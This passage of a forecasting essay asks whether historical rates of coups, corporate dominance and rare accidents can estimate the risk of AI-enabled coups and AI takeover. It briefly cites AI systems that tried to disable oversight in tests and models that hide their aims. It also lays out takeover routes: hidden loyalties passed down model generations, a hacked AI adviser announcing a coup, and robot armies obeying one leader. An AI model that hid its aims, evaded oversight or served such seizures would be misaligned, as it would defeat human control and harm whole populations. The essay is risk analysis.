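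Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy, V-Dem's highest category, which requires effective checks on the executive as well as free elections. V-Dem's data since 1789 show only 35 larger one-year declines. The country is still an electoral democracy in their classification, and its elections remain largely unaffected, so the record of no complete breakdowns stands. But in Treisman's draft, the highest income and age at which a democracy had lost liberal status were $25,000 per person and 44 years, and the United States was well above both. Wealth and age may protect elections better than they protect the courts and the legislature, which someone seeking unchecked power would need to get past.

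The most relevant class of cases for a forecast about a democracy like the United States includes many instances of harm to democratic institutions and a few disputed coup attempts. It includes no complete breakdowns, just as there have been no complete AI takeovers.

### Companies that dominated markets, and one that ruled

Dominant companies are harder to count than coups, because there is no agreed market share above which a company counts as dominant. The best-known cases also differ in the kind of power the company had.

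The British East India Company had the powers of a government. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. It ran courts, fought wars and, by the early 1800s, had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It ruled for about a century, but it depended on a charter from the British state and never used its army against the British government. Parliament tightened its control over the company from 1773 onwards, ended the last of its trading monopolies in 1833 and, after a major rebellion in India, transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858.

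Standard Oil, by contrast, dominated one market, controlling about 90% of oil refining in the United States around 1880. It could pressure railways and ruin competitors, but it had no army and could not tax anyone. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up into 34 companies, and it complied. By then its share had fallen to around two-thirds, as rivals grew up around new oil fields.

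Large companies also tend not to last. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly ten years of listing, whatever their industry. But the study covers all listed companies, not just dominant ones, and most of the disappearances were mergers and acquisitions, which put the same assets under someone else's control. A company's disappearance is therefore a poor measure of whether its owners lost power. Standard Oil's break-up made John D. Rockefeller richer, because he held shares in all the successor companies and their value rose. Two of those companies later became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999.

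Even the largest companies are small compared with the world economy. Walmart and Amazon, which have the highest revenues, each take in about $700 billion a year, or about 0.6% of world output, which is a little over $110 trillion. This overstates their size, because revenue includes the cost of goods that a company buys from others, while measures of output count only the value it adds. Monopolies are familiar, but a company that came to control a quarter of world output would be unprecedented.

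Market dominance and political rule are separate outcomes and need separate counts. Standard Oil and many later companies are direct precedents for a forecast that one company will dominate the market for AI. For a forecast that an AI company will seize a state, they are precedents only for the early step of acquiring money and influence. The East India Company is a closer precedent because it took over territory by force, but it did so abroad and with the backing of a powerful government.

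### How counts go wrong

The easiest mistake is to confuse attempts with successes, since news reports call both "coups". There have been almost 500 coup attempts since 1950, but only about half succeeded, so counting each one as a fallen government roughly doubles the rate. The error is worse when it affects only one side of a comparison. If failed coups count as precedents for power concentration, then AI systems that tried to disable oversight in a test should count as failed attempts at loss of control, though they may deserve less weight because the setting was artificial.

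A convenient start date can make the same data show a rise or a fall. In 2016, Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reported that attempts had been growing less frequent, particularly since the end of the Cold War. That was accurate, but so is the conclusion that coups are surging if the count starts in 2020. In V-Dem's figures, autocratization nearly quadrupled between 2005 and 2025 but fell by 12% between 2021 and 2025. Forecasters can address this by fixing the period before looking at the data or by reporting the rate for several periods. If the conclusion changes with the period, they should say so and use a wider range.

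The third error is to treat linked coups as independent. The 13 African attempts from 2021 to 2023 took place in only nine countries, with three in Sudan and two each in Burkina Faso and Niger. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes an August 2026 attempt in Niger against a junta that had taken power in 2023. Coups also cluster by country over longer periods. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* cites Powell and Thyne's data, which show 23 coups in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984 and 17 in Sudan between 1955 and 2023, but none in South Africa since 1950.

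One coup can make the next more likely by weakening institutions or by showing other officers that coups can work. In Treisman's models, each earlier breakdown of democracy was associated with about four times the risk of another in the Polity data and about three times in V-Dem's, but there was no clear effect in the Freedom House data. Coups can also encourage plotters in neighbouring countries. CFR writes that the group behind the failed coup in Benin knew that conditions in the region were favourable when it acted.

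Links like these weaken the evidence for a trend. Africa's average rate from 1950 to 2010 implies about eight attempts in three years. If attempts were independent, 13 or more would occur in about 8% of three-year periods by chance alone. Clustering makes counts that high more common, so the total from 2021 to 2023 is even weaker evidence that the underlying risk had risen above its long-run level.

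The same caution applies to the safety of rich democracies. Their 380 country-years without a breakdown amount to fewer than 380 independent tests, because they come from only about 20 countries, most of which have been allies of the United States since the Second World War and have faced similar conditions. If robot soldiers made one of these democracies less safe, they would probably make the others less safe at the same time.

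## Adjusting the record of human power seizures for AI

Robot soldiers would matter because every past coup depended on people who could have refused to go along with it. Soldiers can refuse to march on the capital, officials can ignore a new government's orders, and workers can strike. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin, but civil servants refused to cooperate, workers held a general strike, and the new government gave up after about four days. Refusal can also come later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back.

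A forecaster adjusting the historical rate of coups for AI has to work out how that rate depended on human cooperation and how much of that cooperation AI would replace.

### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh uses 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts to explain why about half of coups fail. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Few officers want to fight soldiers from their own country. They also struggle to tell who is winning during a coup, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. So most officers try to join the side they expect to win.

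Suppose an officer prefers the current government. Being on the winning side is worth 3 points to this officer if the government survives and 1 point if the plotters win. Being on the losing side costs 10 points either way. If $p$ is the officer's credence that the coup will succeed, joining it is better than resisting when

$$p-10(1-p)>3(1-p)-10p$$

which simplifies to $p>13/24$, or about 54%. The officer will help to overthrow a government they prefer once the coup looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. If every officer reasons like this, there are two stable outcomes. When they all expect the government to survive, it survives, and when they all expect the coup to succeed, it succeeds, even if most of them wish it hadn't.

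Coup plotters try to make others expect the coup to succeed. They capture a radio station and announce, in terms people will believe, that the old government has fallen and that senior generals support them. They also occupy important buildings, and the lack of public opposition then seems to confirm the announcement. They may also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest supported the old leader, because the others can't safely find out what their colleagues think.

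This helps to explain how very small forces have taken power. 80,000 Hours takes three extreme cases from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: the 60 troops who deposed President Soglo of Dahomey, the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, and the 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The Gabon case is weaker evidence. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* dates it to 1964, a year later than 80,000 Hours does, and describes the plotters as only initially successful. French troops restored M'ba within days, so the coup fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test for success. The plotters could discourage resistance inside Gabon but not intervention by the French government.

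Lists like this also leave out the small forces that failed, so they don't show how often 60 soldiers are enough. They don't show that a coup needs the cooperation of only 60 people, either. In February 1966, 500 soldiers from a Ghanaian army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah, and most of the other 9,500 helped by doing nothing to stop them.

A coup needs a few people to act and many more to stand aside. The second requirement is very hard to meet in mature democracies. According to Forethought, coups are rare there because human soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

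### What AI would change

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) models coups using three inputs: what participants gain if a coup succeeds, how strong the regime is, and how good potential participants' information is. This suggests that forecasters would do better to ask which inputs AI would change, and whether the old coup rate would still be informative after those changes, than to multiply the old rate by a guess. The answers differ for each of Forethought's three risk factors.

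The first is an AI workforce that obeys one leader, which would remove people's power to refuse. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law, so a president attempting a coup could expect little help from them. But current law might allow the military to program robots that simply follow the president's instructions. In civilian government, a leader could use AI to replace the officials who would object to prosecuting opponents or rigging an election. Strikes would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

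Such obedience could arise without a plot. Forethought points out that leaders have legitimate authority, and that it is hard to specify when an AI system should defy them. Developers would have to decide how much legal risk a system may take, and what it should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

Once machines have replaced most soldiers, the historical rate of power seizures will be a weak guide to the future rate. A century without a coup shows that a country's soldiers were loyal to its constitution, or at least thought that their colleagues were. It is little evidence about robots, whose behaviour depends on how their developers ranked the law against the leader's orders. Until most soldiers are replaced, the historical rate remains relevant. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, but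 fielding one such weapon is much less than automating an army.

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Conspirators have always had to recruit people, any of whom could report them, and have usually needed a position inside the state. The head of an AI company might need neither, because they could order the AI systems that do the company's research to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of those successors were running military robots.

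Researchers have built models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought said in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Detection should improve along with deception, but an auditor whose AI is much weaker than the company's might still miss a secret loyalty. The historical coup rate is irrelevant to a takeover through secret loyalties, because Powell and Thyne exclude plotters from outside the state, and no weapons supplier has ever taken over a country through loyalties hidden in its products. Spies are a partial precedent for the deception, but a spy can't be copied across a whole army as an AI model can.

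The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Some uses of such AI would only improve on old methods. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. This serves the same purpose as capturing the radio station, but the message comes from a source each officer already trusts. If AI helps plotters more than their opponents, the historical rate of coups of this kind is a minimum estimate of the future rate, because anyone who could have staged a coup without AI still can.

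Other uses of AI have no historical rate to adjust. Raising a private army today is slow and conspicuous because it takes so many people. Even a secret programme like the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Forethought imagines a company that has replaced its employees with robots and built a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive has the robots manufacture thousands of small drones and seizes power. Standard Oil had no such means of resisting when the US government broke it up in 1911.

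AI could also change how often people try. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of coups reflects the plotters' own risks and rewards and says nothing about the strength of the regimes they attack. In a simple version of this argument, plotters gain $G$ if they win and lose $L$ if they fail, so they act when

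$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If coup plotters would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they wait for a 50% chance of success, which is close to the historical success rate. Suppose AI cuts the loss to a quarter of the gain, perhaps because the plotters have no fellow conspirators who could expose them. They would then act at a 20% chance. If attempts rose from ten to forty as a result, the average number of successful coups would rise from five to eight, even though the success rate fell. A forecaster who adjusted the number of attempts but kept the 50% success rate would predict twenty.

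### What could make coups rarer

AI could also make power seizures less frequent than they have been, so the historical rate is not necessarily a floor. For example, robots might reliably refuse illegal orders and defend the lawful government. A human officer who dislikes a coup may still join it for fear of being on the losing side. A robot without that fear would resist even if the plotters announced on the radio that they had won, so a force of 60 would be unlikely to bluff an army of such robots.

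It is hard to build robots that can recognise an illegal order when the law itself is in dispute. Forethought considers having AI systems defer to a committee that interprets the rules, but then the committee could stage the coup. Courts pose less of a danger today because people would ignore a ruling that handed all power to the judges. Programming robots to do nothing when they are unsure would help plotters, who want most of an army to stay inactive. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for plotters to have the secret loyalty of 10% of military systems if the other 90% stayed inactive in a constitutional crisis.

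Governments could also buy their military AI from several independent suppliers. This resembles counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides armed force among rival bodies so that no single one can seize power. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports De Bruin's statistical evidence that counterbalancing makes a successful coup less likely. However, the suppliers would have to be independent in their design work too. If they all designed their robots with AI from the same developer, one secret loyalty or software flaw could compromise every robot.

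Competition between AI developers would help for a similar reason. If several companies have systems of similar quality, they can inspect one another's work, and no small group has exclusive access to the best ones. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise and governments centralise AI projects. 80,000 Hours notes that this may not happen, for instance if using AI to improve AI gives the leader only a small advantage. Competition would do less to stop a head of state who already commands the robots lawfully.

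Finally, plotters who suspect that their own AI is misaligned may hold back for fear that it will turn on them during or after the coup. Evidence of misalignment could therefore lead a forecaster to consider AI-enabled coups less likely and AI takeover more likely. But misalignment only deters plotters who notice it, and a system that hid its aims well enough to pass a government's tests could probably fool plotters too.

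### How much of the record carries over

Forethought points to the long history of coups and also warns that AI could give new rulers an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". Both points may be true, but the more AI changes how people seize and keep power, the less the number of past coups supports a forecast.

A weighted average shows how large the problem is. Let $w$ be the probability that AI has replaced the human cooperation on which coups depend, and let $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the annual rates of successful coups without and with that change. The overall rate is

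$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{old}}+w\,r_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose a mature democracy has an old rate of 0.1% and a 20% chance that the change has happened. If the new rate is 2%, the overall rate is 0.48%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the change has happened. If the robots reliably uphold the law and the new rate is 0.01%, the overall rate is about 0.08%. The two forecasts differ only in $r_{\text{new}}$, for which there are no cases. A sceptic can fairly call any value of it speculative, but a forecaster who uses only the historical rate also assumes a value, $r_{\text{old}}$.

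Someone who worries about AI-enabled coups can reply that the motives and institutional weaknesses behind past coups still apply even if past rates do not. People have kept attempting coups although failure can mean death. Leaders still want personally loyal subordinates. Governments still relax their scrutiny in emergencies, and people who could object wait to see whether anyone else will.

I think this reply is right about coups in general, but it's weaker for the people most likely to control advanced AI.

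Most past plotters were officers in poor or unstable countries, and few resembled the head of an AI company. The scarcity of attempts in mature democracies doesn't show that powerful people there lack ambition, because they have had little opportunity to act on it. If Capozza is right that plotters wait for good enough odds, a country whose soldiers would refuse to take part will see few attempts however ambitious its generals are. Forethought likewise expects that many potential plotters would act only if an opportunity happened to come up.

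Forecasters can still use research on coups to decide what to look for. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) study how AI agents that run a state's computing infrastructure could leave civilian authorities unable to stop them. They argue that historical cases cannot validate a forecast about such agents but do show which variables a serious model must include, such as what people expect to happen, who commands whom, who can use force, and whose claim to rule others accept.

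Two of their cases show why control of infrastructure is not enough to seize power. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the government kept channels it could use to dispute the plotters' claim that they had already won. In Myanmar in 2021, the military used its control of communications to consolidate power it had already seized through an ordinary human chain of command. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that disabling civilian control of computers would not amount to a coup. Officials and commanders would still have to decide whether to comply, and somebody would have to make the new authority effective. Both would require a human political project.

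That conclusion is convincing for a state with human officials and soldiers, but Forethought's most worrying scenarios begin after AI systems have replaced them. Asking whose compliance a coup needs is still the right approach, though in those scenarios a coup might need almost no people to comply.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) looks beyond coups for a precedent for an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues that throughout history the owners of capital have depended on other people's skills and labour. Industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolution. If AI and robots did both the work and the fighting, elites would no longer have these reasons to share wealth or power. Earlier waves of automation never went that far, so Carvalho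 thinks they may be a poor guide and that the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism.

The comparison fits some colonies better than others. The British in India still needed the people they ruled as soldiers and taxpayers. Settler colonies are closer to what Carvalho fears. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers mainly wanted indigenous people's land and had much less use for their labour. But the settlers were outsiders, whereas Carvalho's elite would emerge within societies whose people start out with votes, courts and some control over how AI develops. Colonial history is therefore better evidence of how badly people can fare under rulers who don't need them than of how likely such rulers are to emerge.

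## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

No country has had an army of machines that obey one leader, and no AI system has been able to overpower a state. A forecast of either threat therefore includes at least one step with no past cases to count. Statisticians have formulas for this situation, and engineers have methods for working around it, but how much either can help depends on why there are no cases.

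### Three kinds of empty record

An event may be missing from the record because it is rare or because it has had few chances to happen. Rich, long-established democracies have gone hundreds of country-years without a successful coup. People have made perhaps ten inventions that seemed capable of wiping out humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and none has done so. Nobody has built an AI system able to take over, so AI takeover has had no chance to happen.

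A trial is an occasion on which the event could happen. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the risk per trial is 10% or 0.1%. If it is 0.1%, 2,000 trials will pass without the event about 14% of the time. If it is 10%, that will practically never happen, so 2,000 trials without the event all but rule out the higher risk. Ten trials without the event are much weaker evidence. They would occur 99% of the time with the lower risk and 35% of the time with the higher one, a likelihood ratio of about 3. With no trials, the record is empty whatever the risk is, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the record is no evidence for either estimate.

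Only the long record of the democracies is strong evidence that an event is rare, and that evidence covers only coups that depend on human soldiers.

### Formulas for zero events

The oldest formula comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that, before any trials, every value of the risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After $n$ trials in which the event happened $s$ times, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

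$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

which is $1/(n+2)$ if the event has never happened. The effect is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without it.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, which gives extra weight to risks close to 0% or 100%. If $n$ trials have produced no events, the estimate is $0.5/(n+1)$, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary trial that counts as half an event.

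The third formula, the rule of three, gives an upper bound. It finds the highest risk at which $n$ quiet trials would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 2,000 trials have passed without the event, the risk per trial is probably below 3 in 2,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

The table applies these formulas to 2,000 trials, 10 trials and none. It also includes a sceptic who starts out thinking the risk is about 1% and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen one event in 100 trials. The sceptic's estimate is $1/(n+100)$.

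| Method | 2,000 trials | 10 trials | No trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.05% | 8.3% | 50% |
| Jeffreys estimate | 0.025% | 4.5% | 50% |
| Sceptic's estimate | 0.048% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.15% | 30% | No bound |

After 2,000 trials, the sceptic and a follower of Laplace almost agree, because the data outweigh their starting assumptions. After ten trials, their estimates differ by a factor of nine. The rule of three is also rough for so few trials, and an exact calculation gives a bound of 26%. With no trials, each person's estimate is the one they started with, and the rule of three can't be used because it would require dividing by zero.

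The 50% in the last column is therefore an assumption, not a finding that AI takeover is as likely as not. Suppose a system able to seize a state is about to exist. It might seize power for itself, for a general or for the company that built it. If a forecaster asks about each outcome separately, Laplace's rule gives each a probability of 50%. These add up to 150%, although at most one of the outcomes can happen first. The answers "50%, because there is no data" and "almost zero, because it has never happened" both rest on assumptions about the risk.

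### What counts as a trial

A forecaster can escape from the last column by counting something else. For instance, AI has existed as a field of research since 1956, which makes 70 years without a takeover. Under Laplace's assumption, the probability of at least one event in the next $m$ trials after $n$ quiet ones is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

so the chance of a takeover in the next ten years would be 10/81, or about 12%. Another forecaster might start the clock with the first AI system able to find and exploit software flaws by itself. That leaves about one year of data, and the chance becomes 10/12, or 83%. The two forecasters use the same formula and agree that no takeover has ever happened. They disagree only about which years to count.

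Neither count is convincing, because a trial is informative only if the event could have happened in it. The first count includes decades when the best AI systems could play chess but do little else. The second requires hacking ability but none of the other abilities a takeover would need. The more strictly a forecaster excludes trials in which a takeover was impossible, the closer the number of trials gets to zero.

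The same choice affects estimates for AI-enabled coups. A forecaster who thinks robot soldiers would behave much like human ones can use hundreds of country-years without a coup in rich democracies, but one who thinks they would remove the main obstacle to a coup has no trials to use. Using the record of dangerous inventions involves a similar choice. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys assumption to that record and got chances of extinction between 0.61% and 6.33%, while acknowledging that what counts as a threatening invention is subjective.

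### When nobody survives to keep the record

Any historical record that people can read will show that human extinction has never happened, because nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes us underestimate the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that we couldn't observe because we wouldn't exist.

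The paper's main example has 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period. If an eruption happens, the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving it. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on about 50 of those, as well as on the 500 planets that had none. Of the 550 planets that still have anyone to study geology, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the risk would underestimate the true 50% risk by a factor of 5.5.

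In general, if the chance of the disaster is $P$ and the chance of surviving it is $Q$, the share of survivors who will find a disaster in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

This share approaches zero as $Q$ does, however large $P$ is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history of the chance of a disaster that would certainly kill everyone.

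Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they couldn't easily have had different evidence. On this view, our long survival is evidence that disasters are rare, because we would be more likely to survive this long if they were.

Thomas imagines a Martian who has always watched the Earth and would still be watching if everyone on Earth had died. The Martian would take our long survival as a sign that the Earth is fairly safe. An Earthling who knows the same facts about the Earth's history has the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same conclusion. The Earthling's only extra knowledge is "I am the Earthling", which has no bearing on volcanoes.

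The figure of 5.5 is correct, but it compares the true risk with the number of eruptions that survivors should expect to find if they already know that risk. A forecaster needs to do the reverse and estimate the risk from the known number of past eruptions.

Suppose people have survived 11 periods with one eruption, and the risk per period is either 50% or 1 in 11, about 9%. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times more likely with the lower risk. Among survivors, having seen one eruption is about 4 times more likely with the higher risk, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two effects favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1. The observed rate of 1 in 11 is therefore a good guide, because the first effect outweighs the second.

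Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas admits that this premise will be controversial, and some philosophers reject it. But the comparison with the Martian is persuasive, and we can't conclude from the 5.5 alone that history is misleading about the risk.

If Thomas is right, we can use our survival as evidence about natural risks. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 67,000 a year.

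None of this helps much with AI. No AI system in those 200,000 years could have taken over, and we know this from what the systems could do, without having to reason about survivorship. The anthropic shadow applies only to events that leave no witnesses. People would remember an AI-enabled coup, or an AI takeover that left them alive, so the absence of such events from the record means they haven't happened.

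### How engineers estimated reactor accidents

In the early 1970s, the United States had about 50 commercial nuclear plants, and the government wanted to know how likely one was to have a meltdown, in which the fuel overheats and melts. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported that reactors of the type it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. This count depended on the choice of reference class. Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, had partly melted in 1966, but it used liquid sodium as a coolant, and the study covered only water-cooled reactors.

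Officials had earlier relied on expert opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll in which experts put the chance of a worst-case accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. The officials who used this figure admitted that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

The *Reactor Safety Study* replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it, and 60 people worked on it over three years. They had no data on meltdowns, but they had plenty on how often parts such as pumps, pipes and valves fail and how often operators make mistakes.

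The engineers began with event trees. Each tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits wherever a safety system could work or fail. The branches lead to thousands of possible accidents. To estimate how often each safety system would fail, the engineers drew fault trees of the broken parts and human errors that could cause the failure. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up the results for the paths that ended in a meltdown.

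Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that two backup pumps each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail once in every 10,000 times, so a pipe will burst with no backup cooling once in 10 million reactor-years. But if both pumps also depend on the same power supply, which fails once in every 1,000 times, the backup cooling fails about once in every 900 times, and the accident becomes about 11 times more likely. An engineer who overlooked the shared power supply would underestimate the risk even with correct data for every pump.

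The final estimate was 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year with the 100 reactors that the engineers expected by about 1980. They said their accident probabilities could be off by about a factor of five either way, which would put the true rate between 1 meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years and 1 per 100,000.

### How the estimate compares with the later record

Officials wanted to use the study to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the project by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. An outside committee praised the study's methods but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for playing down the uncertainty. The NRC disowned the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

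The accident revived interest in the study because the engineers had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. But by the engineers' own figures, the chance of a meltdown within three and a half years was under 2%, even if 100 reactors had been running the whole time.

A fair test of the 1975 estimate needs a longer record. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count three to five accidents that damaged a reactor's core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, which counts as one or three because three reactors melted. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* reports over 20,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide. Together, these figures give a rate of about one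 accident per 4,000 to 7,000 reactor-years, three to five times the 1975 estimate.

The formulas for zero events would have done worse than the engineers. After 200 reactor-years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 1 in 200 per reactor-year, and the Jeffreys estimate gives about 1 in 400. Both are at least ten times the rate observed later, while the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of three to five. The engineers came closer because they used what was known about pumps, valves and operators, which the formulas ignore.

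This comparison favors the engineers because reactors improved after Three Mile Island, as they knew reactors would, so the later record should have been better than a prediction about the reactors of 1975. It is also unfair to them, because they made no claim about reactors like the one at Chernobyl, which had a different design. The United States alone has had one accident of the kind they estimated in very roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate were exactly right, the chance of at least one in that time would still have been about 20%, so the American record doesn't refute it.

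Later safety analyses compare less well with the accident record. Sornette and colleagues took the most cautious figures from analyses of this kind, 1 damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years and 1 large release of radioactivity per 100,000. By 2012 the world's reactors had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation, so these figures implied about one damaged core and 0.1 large releases. The actual totals were three to five damaged cores and two to four large releases. They warn that numbers this small are unreliable. If the expected number of damaged cores is one, three or more will still occur about 8% of the time. The gap for large releases is harder to attribute to chance, although Chernobyl again accounts for part of it.

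One explanation is that the engineers analysed each reactor separately and assumed ideal surroundings and a good safety culture. The tsunami at Fukushima damaged three reactors at once, much as the shared power supply in the example disables both pumps. Sornette and colleagues also examined 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, most far smaller, and found that an event ten times as costly was only about five times as rare. In the standard analyses, engineers had assumed that the worst accidents were much rarer than that, and they underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found these safety analyses too optimistic.

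### Could the same method work for AI?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the difference between engineers' data and AI forecasters' opinions is one of degree. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large set of trials to draw on either. The essay argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

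Engineers who built fault trees for reactors had failure rates for most of the parts in their diagrams. Fault trees for AI takeover and AI-enabled coups would need rates that nobody has measured, such as how often safety tests miss a hidden aim, or a hidden loyalty in the case of a coup, in a system more capable than any that exists today.

According to Sornette and colleagues, the standard reactor analyses include only unintentional human errors. A coup plotter or an AI system trying to gain power would deliberately look for moments when safeguards were out of service, and better data would not remove this difference. Against such an adversary, safeguards that fail independently in ordinary use may all fail together, in which case multiplying their failure rates would give a risk estimate that is far too low. Fault trees can still help a forecaster find weak points, which also turned out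 to be their best use in nuclear safety.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every estimate of this kind depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. Let $r$ be the risk according to the argument, $f$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $q$ the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is then

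$$(1-f)\,r+f\,q$$

A safety report gives only $r$, the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose the report puts this at 1 in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term of the formula is then 1 in a million, and the total is very nearly the same. The reader's estimate of the risk should therefore be about 1,000 times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

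A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory in the nineteenth century when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because his theory of heat left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

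Ord and colleagues' main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety argument for a collider in New York State had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to establish. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers pointed out that the argument left out the anthropic shadow. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right, the correction was mistaken instead, but either way careful experts made an error in an argument about the survival of the planet.

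For most estimates, a mistake in the reasoning could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, so allowing for mistakes hardly changes estimates in the middle. But if a report's estimate is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so allowing for mistakes should raise the estimate. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, so a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an AI takeover because of one long argument should become less sure.

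The correction therefore matters most for very confident claims, which people make about both threats. Someone may argue that AI takeover is impossible because of how current systems work, but that conclusion holds only if the argument is right. Treisman's lowest estimate for a democratic breakdown in the United States, 0.00002% a year, has the same weakness. If there is a 1% chance that the statistical model behind it is wrong, and the true risk in that case is the 0.07% that Treisman got from V-Dem's data, the total risk is about 36 times the original estimate.

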